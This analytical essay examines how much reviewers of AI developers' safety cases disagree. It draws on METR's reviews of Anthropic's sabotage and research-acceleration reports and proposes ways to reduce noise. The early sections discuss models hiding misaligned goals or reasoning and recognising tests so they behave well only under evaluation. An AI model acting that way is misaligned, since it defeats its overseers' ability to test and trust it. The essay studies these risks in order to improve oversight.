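METR, an outside research group that has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, has produced the best public record of a second reader judging an AI developer's safety evidence. It has reviewed two of Anthropic's sabotage reports and one section in each of two later Risk Reports. These reviews are not noise audits, because METR knew Anthropic's conclusions before it started reading, and each review gives the team's agreed view without recording members' individual views.

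### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had listed nine ways this could happen, and METR agreed that each contributed little risk. It was less sure about the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. A model might hide a simple bad motive without writing out any reasoning, for instance if it had learned to recognise tests and behave well in them.

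That worry grew with the next model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, agrees that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". But METR rated its agreement as "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the results. METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities.

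METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* made the sharpest criticism. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR agreed largely because of its own tests of the model and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research.

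METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. An auditor who gave both organisations only that evidence might therefore have recorded opposite verdicts, although the published documents show agreement.

In these three reviews METR rated 36 claims. The table counts the ratings.

| Report | Claims | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain | Significant problems in the reasoning |
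|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| Automated R&D, February 2026 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 27 | 7 | 2 | 14 |

METR rejected none of the claims, but it found significant problems in the reasoning behind 14 of them. Someone who compared only the verdicts would conclude that the two organisations hardly differed.

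The counts of 3 and 8 problems come from different stages of review, so the increase does not show that METR became stricter or that Anthropic's work got worse. The pilot figures come from METR's final review, after Anthropic had responded to a draft. METR raised 6 significant and 17 minor issues in that draft, and 3 and 9 in the final version. The Opus 4.6 figures describe Anthropic's report as METR first received it. After Anthropic revised that report, METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues. A noise audit would record the reviewers' opinions before any such exchange, when they were furthest apart.

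The exchanges improved the evidence. During the pilot, Anthropic told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Reviewers working alone from the original file would probably all have accepted the first answer.

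Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR both reviewed the pilot report. METR received a draft of the Anthropic team's review shortly after starting its own, so comparing the two would not show how far independent reviewers differ.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 report and the February Risk Report. It let METR announce that the reviews were under way, so the public might have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to cover only the removal of sensitive information. If a developer can veto publication, the published reviews may understate how often outside reviewers disagree with it.

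### A survey of sixteen Anthropic employees

Anthropic came closer to measuring disagreement among its own staff when it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. It relied mainly on their answers in deciding that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Both of METR's 2026 reviews of the model criticise the survey.

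At first, three employees said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR later learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different".

The sixteen people split five to eleven, so 55 of the 120 possible pairs disagreed, or 46 per cent. This rate is in the same range as that of the ethics committees that judged a single difficult study. After the follow-up, no pair among the fifteen who had answered disagreed. Nothing published suggests that the employees had seen new test results in between.

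Anthropic wrote that the five had either been forecasting "an easier or different threshold" or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may well be true, but Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk, so it did not find out whether any of the other eleven had been thinking of a harder threshold than the official one. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five strongly, although it saw only summaries of the conversations.

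The survey's wording may have hidden further disagreement. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent and one who put it at 45 per cent would have ticked the same box. The survey's title named the capability level Anthropic wanted to rule out, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and the option of entering any percentage.

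Even with better questions, the survey would not be a noise audit, because the employees judged only one case and answered from their own experience of the model. That experience must have varied, so some of the 46 per cent reflects differences in what they had seen the model do.

### The dispute over a factor of two

By the summer of 2026, the question had shifted from whether a model could replace a junior researcher to how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research as a whole. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra explains that Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of progress, plausibly due to AI, relative to the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work.

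Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts the public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", with the private version that METR read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

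METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

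The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. Suppose the true speed-up follows a bell curve centred on 1.97, with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure). The chance that it exceeds 2 is 46 per cent. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was too high and the centre should be 1.8, the chance is still 25 per cent. In both cases, a reviewer who asks whether the best estimate has reached 2 will answer no, but one who asks whether a doubling is plausible could easily answer yes.

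Anthropic and METR may therefore have disagreed very little about the facts. Both considered it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, but they differed over how to describe an estimate just below that threshold. The wording still matters a great deal, because a crossed threshold calls for a fuller assessment, while "not yet" suggests there is time left.

Unlike METR, readers of the public report had only the "not yet". If an outside panel had judged the public version and an inside panel the private one, an auditor could have mistaken the effect of the missing sentence for a difference in how strict the panels were.

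### METR's October assessment and what Anthropic redacted

METR then examined the speed-up directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. Anthropic did not pay them. One evaluator had been in job talks with Anthropic but declined its offer, and a colleague without that conflict checked this evaluator's work.

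Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR's analysts all had the same data, so the choice of method alone could have put two of them on opposite sides of the threshold.

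Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR does not appear to have published its members' individual estimates. An anonymous list of them would have shown how far the members disagreed without revealing Anthropic's secrets.

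Outsiders cannot easily repeat the exercise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

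The five redactions in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report had been much less important. METR thought that publishing those passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding. But METR says much of the evidence hidden in the October assessment "had multiple plausible interpretations". Qualified readers would be especially likely to disagree about such evidence, and hardly any of them can see it.

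Sam McCandlish, who as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the two people who approve its Risk Reports, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa quotes him as writing that AI was speeding up the research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His agreement is some reassurance, but he commented after reading METR's conclusions, and an audit would have needed his estimate before he read them.

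### Different questions behind the figures

Estimates of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic range from a factor of about 1.15 to 12. Most of these figures measure different things, so the range overstates the noise.

| Speed-up | Source | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 to 1.3 | Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | What he had expected for 2026 |
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic, September 2026 | Estimate published with Claude Opus 5.5 |
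| 1.9 | METR | Growth in benchmark scores |
| 1.97 | METR, from Anthropic's figures | One leading indicator in the August report |
| More than 2 | Kwa | A researcher's total output, from coding agents alone |
| About 10 | Cotra | Researchers' working speed, inferred from a doubling of progress |
| About 12 | Anthropic staff, informal polls | How much faster they do their own work |

The first two figures come from Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the last from Brinsa. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains how a doubling of progress could be consistent with a tenfold increase in researchers' speed:

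1. Progress in AI comes from better methods and from more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.
2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from the computing power used for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the first speeds up, the work has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods, or between 4 and 9 times.
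3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need a larger and larger boost to keep going at the new pace. After several months, Cotra guesses, it might be about 10 times.

Each step depends on rough assumptions, and Cotra says the result could be substantially higher or lower. But two reviewers who answer "2" and "10" could agree completely if one is describing the company's progress and the other its researchers' speed.

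Kwa (2026) started instead from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so the overall gain must be smaller, but it was above a factor of 2 in every model Kwa tried. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree, a rare public sign of disagreement inside the organisation, but does not say how many or why.

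There was the same confusion about an earlier claim that a new model had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one reading, in which AI would be as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely, but someone who thought "productive" referred to writing code might have accepted the claim.

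Differing definitions explain Greenblatt's forecast less well, since he seems to have been predicting something close to what METR measured. But he did not have Anthropic's internal data, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Cotra's view that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold does not contradict METR's more cautious "plausible", because METR was referring to July's models and Cotra was referring to progress up to October. To measure noise, an auditor would have to give all these people the same data and definition of speed, and ask them about the same date.

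### Three psychiatrists and the same chatbot answers

Jafari and colleagues' study of AI answers to mental health questions was designed much more like a noise audit. Three psychiatrists separately rated the same answers, using the same instructions and scoring guide. Across the pooled ratings, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was only 0.27, so about a quarter of the variation reflected differences between the answers. The psychiatrists agreed least about answers on suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could do the most harm.

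If 0.27 is the ICC for a single psychiatrist's ratings, averaging the ratings of all three would raise it to only about 0.53, and reaching 0.8 would take eleven psychiatrists.

In interviews, one psychiatrist described putting immediate safety first, another wanted above all to keep the person talking, and the third paid most attention to the person's culture. Suppose a chatbot replies to a message about self-harm by giving a crisis number and ending the conversation. The first psychiatrist might score this 5 out of 5, and the second might score it 1 because the person is now alone. Someone who saw only the average of 3 would think the answer was mediocre, which neither psychiatrist believes.

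The study is limited as evidence about release decisions. It had only three raters, who judged single answers rather than a file about a whole model and did not have to decide whether to release anything. A release reviewer could also find the chatbot's replies imperfect and still think the safeguards adequate. But disagreement was concentrated in the most dangerous subjects, which is a good reason for an auditor to report separately how far reviewers disagree on high-stakes cases, since an average over all cases could hide it.

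### AI safety scorecards

For the AI Safety Index, published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, a panel of experts reads material about several AI developers and grades each company's safety practices. The published grades are averages, and the institute does not appear to release each expert's grades, so readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed. A C could mean that every expert chose C, or that half chose A and half chose F.

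Published ratings of developers' safety frameworks have the same gap, as far as outsiders can tell. If the institute released anonymized individual grades, anyone could calculate level and pattern noise, at least for the parts that every expert graded. That would measure how much outside experts disagree about companies, so it would not show how consistently a developer's own staff judge a model.

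### Disagreement that carries information

The psychiatrists' disagreement points to a serious objection to noise audits. If each of them applied a considered principle, their disagreement was evidence that competent professionals hold incompatible views about what a good answer is, not random error to be removed. A developer that trained all three to give the same ratings would improve its ICC but lose that information. Doherty and colleagues made a similar point about differences that come from people's training and experience.

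Release reviewers could disagree for equally good reasons. One might distrust any safeguard that depends on people watching alerts at night, having seen one fail. Another might give little weight to a test that the model could have recognised as a test, as METR did with Opus 4.6. If a developer first responds to an audit by making these reviewers agree with the others, it will lose the warnings it hired them to give.

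Developers still need to measure disagreement, even though the objection is right about what they should do with it. A patient in distress talks to one chatbot. If the psychiatrist who rates its training data puts safety first, the chatbot will learn that approach without anyone at the company having chosen it over the alternatives. A release case may also go to only one expert. Differences between experts are useful only if someone collects several opinions and compares them.

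Each reviewer's judgment can also be reasonable even when the organisation does not want the judgments to vary, so the organisation has to say which differences it wants. The spread of judgments alone does not show whether a difference reflects a valuable warning, a misunderstanding or a reviewer's bad day.

### Separating informative disagreement from noise

An auditor can learn more by having the reviewers judge the same case twice, both times without seeing one another's ratings. They first judge it in the usual way. The auditor then gives them all the same written definitions and asks each one to state the highest risk they would accept, before they judge the case again.

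In this invented example, four reviewers estimate the chance that a model will contribute to severe harm within a year.

| Reviewer | First estimate | Estimate with shared definition | Highest acceptable risk | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2% | 6% | 5% | Hold |
| X | 14% | 7% | 10% | Release |
| Y | 6% | 6% | 10% | Hold |
| Z | 20% | 20% | 10% | Hold |

W and X began 12 points apart because W counted only disasters with thousands of deaths as severe harm, while X counted any incident with more than 50 deaths. Once they used the same definition, they were 1 point apart. The other 11 points were noise that a definition of severe harm on the cover sheet would have prevented.

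Reviewers W and X still reach opposite verdicts because W accepts a risk of up to 5 per cent and X accepts up to 10. These limits imply that W considers releasing an unsafe model 19 times as bad as holding back a safe one, while X considers it 9 times as bad. More evidence about the model would not settle this disagreement, so the developer's leaders have to choose a limit.

Y's verdict conflicts with Y's own numbers, which support release. Y may have a worry that the estimate leaves out, so the auditor should ask. If Y cannot give a reason, or chooses "release" when shown the case again six weeks later, occasion noise probably explains the original verdict.

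Z's estimate has not moved. Z might have noticed a failed test on page 7 that the others missed, which would make Z the most valuable member of the panel. But if Z gives every model about 20 per cent, including ones with excellent safeguards, Z is probably stricter than the others. Persistence alone does not make a disagreement informative, because reviewers can also persist in a prejudice. The auditor needs to check whether Z can point to evidence and whether Z does better than the others on cases with known answers.

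Some estimates would change on a second reading even without new definitions. If the panel is large enough, the auditor can randomly choose half the reviewers to judge the file again without the definitions. If their estimates converge as much as the other half's, the definitions did not cause the convergence.

Anthropic's survey shows why everyone should go through the same steps. Anthropic went back to only five of the 16 employees, so their new answers are equally consistent with a misunderstanding and with a reluctance to remain in the minority. The company could have sent all 16 a precise definition of the threshold and asked each for a new percentage. If the five had then changed their minds and the other eleven had not, the original disagreement would probably have been about the definition.

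The psychiatrists worked from a common scoring guide, so vague wording probably explains less of their disagreement. Different principles could plausibly explain it, but people can also find a principle to justify a rating they have already given. A stricter test would be to write down each psychiatrist's approach and have someone else use it to predict that psychiatrist's ratings of new answers. Accurate predictions would show that the psychiatrists were applying different principles consistently. If the predictions were no better than guesses, most of the disagreement would look like noise.

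Shared definitions would probably remove most of the disagreement in the dispute over a factor of two. Anthropic and METR would need to agree on the date, the earlier period to compare with, and whether the threshold requires a best estimate of 2 or only that 2 be plausible. They might still disagree about how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR guessed about 80 per cent but called that figure substantially uncertain, according to Bot Mutiny, and Brinsa writes that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus. Because this disagreement is about facts, separate estimates from METR's team and Anthropic's researchers, each with reasons, would show where to look for better evidence.

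## Changing the sign-off process after the audit

A developer needs to know which kind of noise is largest, not just that its reviewers typically differ by 10 points, because a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another. If every reviewer missed the same planted flaw, the problem is a shared error, and making the reviewers more consistent would not solve it.

| Audit result | Likely cause | Change to try |
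|---|---|---|
| High level noise | Reviewers apply different standards | A common scale with worked reference cases |
| High pattern noise | Reviewers weigh parts of the argument differently | Separate ratings of each part before the verdict |
| High occasion noise | A reviewer's judgement shifts from day to day | A second reading |
| Insiders pass models that outsiders hold | Shared information or incentives | Different reviewers |
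| Reviewers miss known-answer cases | Misleading evidence, or too little expertise | Better evidence or different reviewers |

The earlier example with four reviewers shows the most each remedy could achieve. Its estimated variance of 110 consisted of 55.8 for level noise, 35.4 for stable pattern noise and 18.8 for occasion noise. A common scale that removed all level noise would cut system noise from 10.5 to 7.4 points. Removing all stable pattern noise would cut it to 8.6, and removing all occasion noise only to 9.6, so the developer in that example should start with the common scale.

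Kahneman and colleagues argue that a few simple remedies can reduce noise and bias. The evidence is uneven, and most of it comes from hiring and research grants, because nobody appears to have published a trial with release reviewers.

### A common scale with reference cases

Reviewers who seem to differ in strictness may mean different things by the same number. A developer can reduce this problem by attaching reference cases to points on the scale. A small group, which should include outsiders, picks about five release cases, agrees on a rating for each and writes down its reasons. At least two should lie close to the pass mark, where differences in strictness change verdicts. For example, the reference case at 65 might have good safeguards but two vacancies in its monitoring team, while the case at 75 has the same safeguards and a full team. A similar model with one vacancy would then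 belong at about 70.

Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, tested brief training of this kind. They randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch an 11-minute video or no video. The video explained the nine-point scale of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, and gave the correct scores for several example proposals. The professors then scored four one-sentence descriptions of proposals. The ICC was 0.89 with the video and 0.61 without it, and 74 per cent of scores were correct with the video, compared with 35 per cent without it. The benefit did not vary with experience.

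Release reviewers would almost certainly gain less, because the test measured only whether the professors knew what each number meant. The descriptions came word for word from the NIH's scoring guide, and the professors did not have to evaluate any research.

Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, tested a simpler remedy on real applications to a Norwegian foundation. They randomly assigned 42 reviewers to receive either individual reports comparing their scores with the whole committee's or only general figures about the committee. Over a year, the average gap between two reviewers of the same application fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points out of ten in the group with individual reports and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the other. The difference between the groups was not significant. The reports showed reviewers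 how their scores compared but did not explain how to interpret the criteria, so a developer should not expect much from telling reviewers that they are strict.

The effect of training can also wear off. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a trial at the *British Medical Journal* in which reviewers found more errors in manuscripts after using a self-taught course, but the improvement did not seem to last. Safety reviewers could reread the reference cases before each major release.

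### Rating each part before the whole

Two reviewers with the same average strictness can still react differently to the same file, and a common scale may not change that. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, propose a procedure called the mediating assessments protocol. Using the steps listed in *Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a developer could adapt it as follows:

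1. Before anyone reads the file, list the questions on which the decision depends. They might include whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous ability, how well the safeguards resist attack, and whether staff could detect misuse after release.
2. Ask a different analyst to prepare the evidence on each question.
3. Have reviewers rate each part privately, compare it with past cases where possible, and say how confident they are.
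4. Discuss the parts one at a time.
5. Only then ask each reviewer for an overall verdict.

Reviewers can still use their intuition at the end. Kahneman said in an interview reported by the NZ Herald an essential purpose of the protocol is "basically to delay intuition". Without that delay, a reviewer who likes the first few pages may read the rest too generously.

Separate ratings can also show why reviewers disagree. Suppose B and C both rate the tests at 80, the safeguards at 75 and the monitoring at 40, but B wants to release the model and C wants to hold it. They agree about the evidence but disagree about how much weak monitoring matters. The company's leaders can settle that with a rule, such as no release if monitoring scores below 50. If B had rated the monitoring at 80, the rule would not settle the disagreement, and the two would need to compare what they had read.

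The best evidence for structure comes from job interviews, because researchers can check later how well the people hired did the job. In a structured interview, candidates answer the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers by a set method. In an unstructured one, the interviewer talks freely and forms a general impression. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average correlation between interview score and job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Structure therefore seems to improve accuracy as well as consistency. But the benefit varies widely, and in about one setting in ten the correlation for structured interviews would be below 0.18.

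Interviewers also agree more when their interviews are structured. Judge, Higgins and Cable (2000) report that a 1995 meta-analysis found an average reliability of 0.59 for highly structured individual interviews and 0.37 for unstructured ones. A newer meta-analysis, *Employment Interview Reliability*, found less agreement than expected when different interviewers held highly structured interviews separately.

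Structure may help release reviewers less than it helps interviewers. One benefit of a structured interview is that interviewers hear answers to the same questions, but release reviewers in an audit already read the same file.

### Private estimates before the meeting

Before reviewers discuss a case, the developer should collect their ratings privately. The chair can then show the range without names and ask for the reasons behind the highest and lowest ratings. After the discussion, everyone rates the case again in private, and the developer keeps both sets of ratings.

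Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, found that discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer together but did not bring the panels closer to each other. They recruited 42 experienced scientists to four panels that closely imitated the NIH's and reviewed applications from the same pool of 25. Three reviewers scored each application before their panel met. Agreement within panels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.09 before discussion and 0.55 afterwards. Between panels, it fell from 0.23 to 0.10.

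In one meeting, three reviewers started from an average score of 3, on a scale where 1 is best, and each announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that they had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score, and all three changed to 5. The three reviewers on another panel also started from an average of 3, and they finished at 3.

The study had only four panels, and only 12 applications came up for discussion in more than one of them, so the fall in agreement between panels may be due to chance. But neither this study nor the NeurIPS experiment, where agreement between committees barely rose, supports the idea that discussion leads separate groups to the same answer.

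Discussion may also change fewer decisions than people expect. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10 to 13 per cent of proposals across the funding line. A developer could occasionally give the same release case to two groups to check whether its meetings reach repeatable conclusions.

### Averaging and second readings

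Averaging reviewers' judgments reduces their individual errors, whatever the cause. If reviewers err independently, the noise in the average equals one reviewer's noise divided by the square root of the number of reviewers.

Suppose the whole pool of reviewers would rate a model 75 on average, the pass mark is 70, and system noise is 10.5 points. If ratings follow a bell curve, a single reviewer would fail this model 32 per cent of the time. The average rating from three reviewers would be below the pass mark 20 per cent of the time, and the average from nine 8 per cent of the time. Borderline cases therefore need many reviewers. *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review* reaches the same conclusion about grant applications with nearly equal scores. A developer could start with three reviewers and add more only if their average rating is close to the pass mark.

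The developer should also choose in advance the formula for combining ratings. In the 1995 meta-analysis of interviews, Conway and colleagues found that multiple ratings were useful when combined mechanically, but found no evidence that they helped when combined by judgement.

A reviewer can reduce occasion noise by rating the file again after a week or more, without looking at the earlier rating, and averaging the two. In the worked example, this would halve the occasion variance but reduce system noise only from 10.5 to 10.0 points. Averaging with a second, independent reviewer's rating instead would reduce it to 7.4. A second reading by the same reviewer therefore makes most sense when only one person is qualified, or when the rating is close to the pass mark.

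A structured sign-off form doesn't remove the need for another noise audit. HealthDay's *Diagnostic interviews may not be reliable for behavioral health diagnoses* (2026) reports on a meta-analysis of 46 studies in which people went through the same standardised psychiatric interview twice. Agreement between the two diagnoses, measured by pooled kappa, was 0.69. Some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in the patients between interviews, which could not happen with a written release case.

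### When reviewers agree on the wrong answer

In an earlier example, insiders rated every case 15 points higher than outsiders did. If the insiders trained on reference cases they had rated themselves, their ratings would move closer to one another, but the 15-point gap with the outsiders would remain.

If reviewers found a planted flaw in the test records but missed it when they read the company's summary first, the developer should change how it presents the evidence. Reviewers could read the records before the summary, and the file could list every test that staff ran, including failed ones. Someone outside the evaluation team could also write the summary.

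If outsiders found the flaw but insiders missed it whether or not they had the summary, the developer should change the reviewers. It could give outsiders a vote, and let the board choose and pay them so that they do not depend on the team behind the launch. The strongest evidence for such a change is the Gujarat trial, where a new system for choosing, paying and checking auditors cut false reports by 80 per cent.

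Adding reviewers with a different background can change decisions too. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a funder that brought patients and other stakeholders into a second phase of review. Only 13 of the 25 best-scoring proposals after that phase had been in the top 25 after the first. The new reviewers appeared to score more critically than the scientists. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the change may be noise, and nobody knows which list was better. A developer could check whether its new reviewers are more accurate by giving them fresh known-answer cases.

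### How many approvals to require

Return to the three reviewers who err independently and each wrongly pass an unsafe model 20 per cent of the time. Suppose each also wrongly blocks a safe model 20 per cent of the time. A majority passes an unsafe model if exactly two reviewers err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4 per cent

The same calculation gives the share of safe models that a majority vote blocks. If the developer requires unanimity, 0.8 per cent of unsafe models pass, as before. But a safe model needs three correct verdicts, so the panel blocks 48.8 per cent of safe models (1 − 0.8³).

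A compromise is to release a model if all three reviewers approve, block it if two or more object, and, if only one objects, have a fourth reviewer decide. The table compares the rules for 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe, and counts a wrong release as 20 times as bad as a wrong delay.

| Rule | Unsafe models passed | Safe models blocked | Wrong releases | Wrong delays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
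| One reviewer | 20% | 20% | 20 | 180 | 580 |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 10.4% | 10.4 | 94 | 302 |
| Unanimity of three | 0.8% | 48.8% | 0.8 | 439 | 455 |
| Fourth reviewer after one objection | 2.7% | 18.1% | 2.7 | 163 | 217 |

The fourth-reviewer rule is the best choice when a wrong release is between 9 and 144 times as bad as a wrong delay. Below 9, a majority rule is better, and above 144, requiring unanimity is better. Someone who thinks a wrong release could kill thousands of people may well choose a ratio above 144. Unanimity is also easier to accept when a delay means another week of testing, which does less harm than ending the project.

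The results hold only if the reviewers' errors are independent. With the shared error described earlier, all three reviewers would pass about 10 per cent of unsafe models, so unanimity would give far less protection than the table suggests. The fourth reviewer should also judge the case without knowing how the others voted.

### AI models as extra reviewers

An AI model can read a long release case in minutes, so a developer could easily add several to a review panel. But their judgments would also be noisy, and the models would share some errors.

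A model can give very similar overall results each time it judges the same material. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) had AI judges decide whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had behaved deceptively in 120 conversations. One judge, GPT-5.5 itself, scored the whole set five more times and passed between 81 and 83 per cent of the conversations each time. These totals do not show whether it passed the same conversations every time.

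The choice of judge mattered much more. Different judge models passed between 80 and 95 per cent of the same conversations. Two judges with almost equal pass rates, 80 and 82 per cent, both flagged 10 conversations but disagreed on another 26.

AI models also disagree when rules are unclear. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models whether each requirement in a set of rules could be settled by a fixed check or needed judgement. A computer can check that a company keeps its logs for 24 months, for example, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". Kappa between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases but 0.20 to 0.50 on regulatory text, including the EU's AI Act. Rewording a borderline requirement without changing its meaning made one model reverse its answer 33 per cent of the time and another 44 per cent.

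Some of these models were old by 2026, but a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added was the most likely to rely on a fixed check when the rule required judgement.

More detailed instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them reliable. Rhodes gave them a decision procedure with worked examples, and 71 disputed requirements became unanimous. Those unanimous answers were right only 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 88.8 per cent where the models had agreed without the procedure and examples. A different set of equally correct examples raised the figure to 75.9 per cent. Another AI model supplied most of the answers treated as correct, so the percentages are approximate. Still, a developer that writes reference cases for people or AI models should test those reference cases on cases with known answers before relying on them.

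AI models can also all agree and be wrong. When all four models in Rhodes's study agreed that a fixed check would be enough, they were right 97 per cent of the time on regulatory text but 83 per cent of the time on the rules for an AI system that handles credit.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found a similar problem in medicine. Afrasyab cut half of the user's last message from medical questions, had four models answer them, and then had the same four judge whether each answer had allowed for the missing information. Afrasyab, who is also a physician, and two clinicians judged a sample of 50 answers. The stricter of the two clinicians rejected 24 of them.

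| Rule for the AI judges | Answers passed that the stricter clinician rejected | Answers rejected that this clinician passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 17 | 1 |
| At least two of four | 16 | 1 |
| At least three of four | 12 | 3 |
| All four | 8 | 3 |

All four judges passed 8 of the 24 rejected answers. If they had erred independently, their individual error rates imply that only about 2 would have received four passes. The clinician's opinion is not definitive, since the more lenient clinician would have rejected only 5 of the answers that all four judges passed. But the judges' shared leniency probably explains much of the gap between 2 and 8.

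The judges may also favour models from their own company. GPT-5.5 rated 14 per cent of its own answers as too confident, while the other three judges put the figure at 30 per cent. Part of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model. After Afrasyab allowed for that, about 11 of the 16 percentage points remained, but that figure is too uncertain to prove favouritism in GPT-5.5's case. The evidence of a preference was stronger across all four judges.

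A developer should not count its own model as an independent reviewer of that model or its close relatives. It could use other companies' models, although it may not want to send those companies a confidential file. Running an open-weight model on its own servers would avoid this problem.

AI models would be more useful for finding possible flaws than for voting on a release. A model can point to the page where a summary contradicts the test records, and a person can check the claim in a few minutes. If the model is wrong, the developer loses only that time, whereas a mistaken vote to approve might count towards a release.

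### The case against reducing noise

Every remedy takes time from people who could be testing the model. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days. A six-week review would take up more than a third of that interval. If an audit finds that reviewers rarely reach opposite verdicts and miss few planted flaws, the developer may do better to spend the time on more tests.

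Teams can also game rigid rules. If a release needs a score of 70 on each of five listed questions, the team that writes the file will learn what earns a 70 and may neglect a danger not on the list. To counter this, the developer can replace some reference cases each year and always ask what the listed questions leave out.

But teams can also exploit noise. Suppose a team submits an unsafe model three times without fixing it, and a new panel decides by majority vote each time. If the panels err independently, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.896³, or 28 per cent, compared with 10.4 per cent for a single attempt. Developers could remove most of this advantage by allowing a blocked model to return only with new evidence, and only to the same reviewers.

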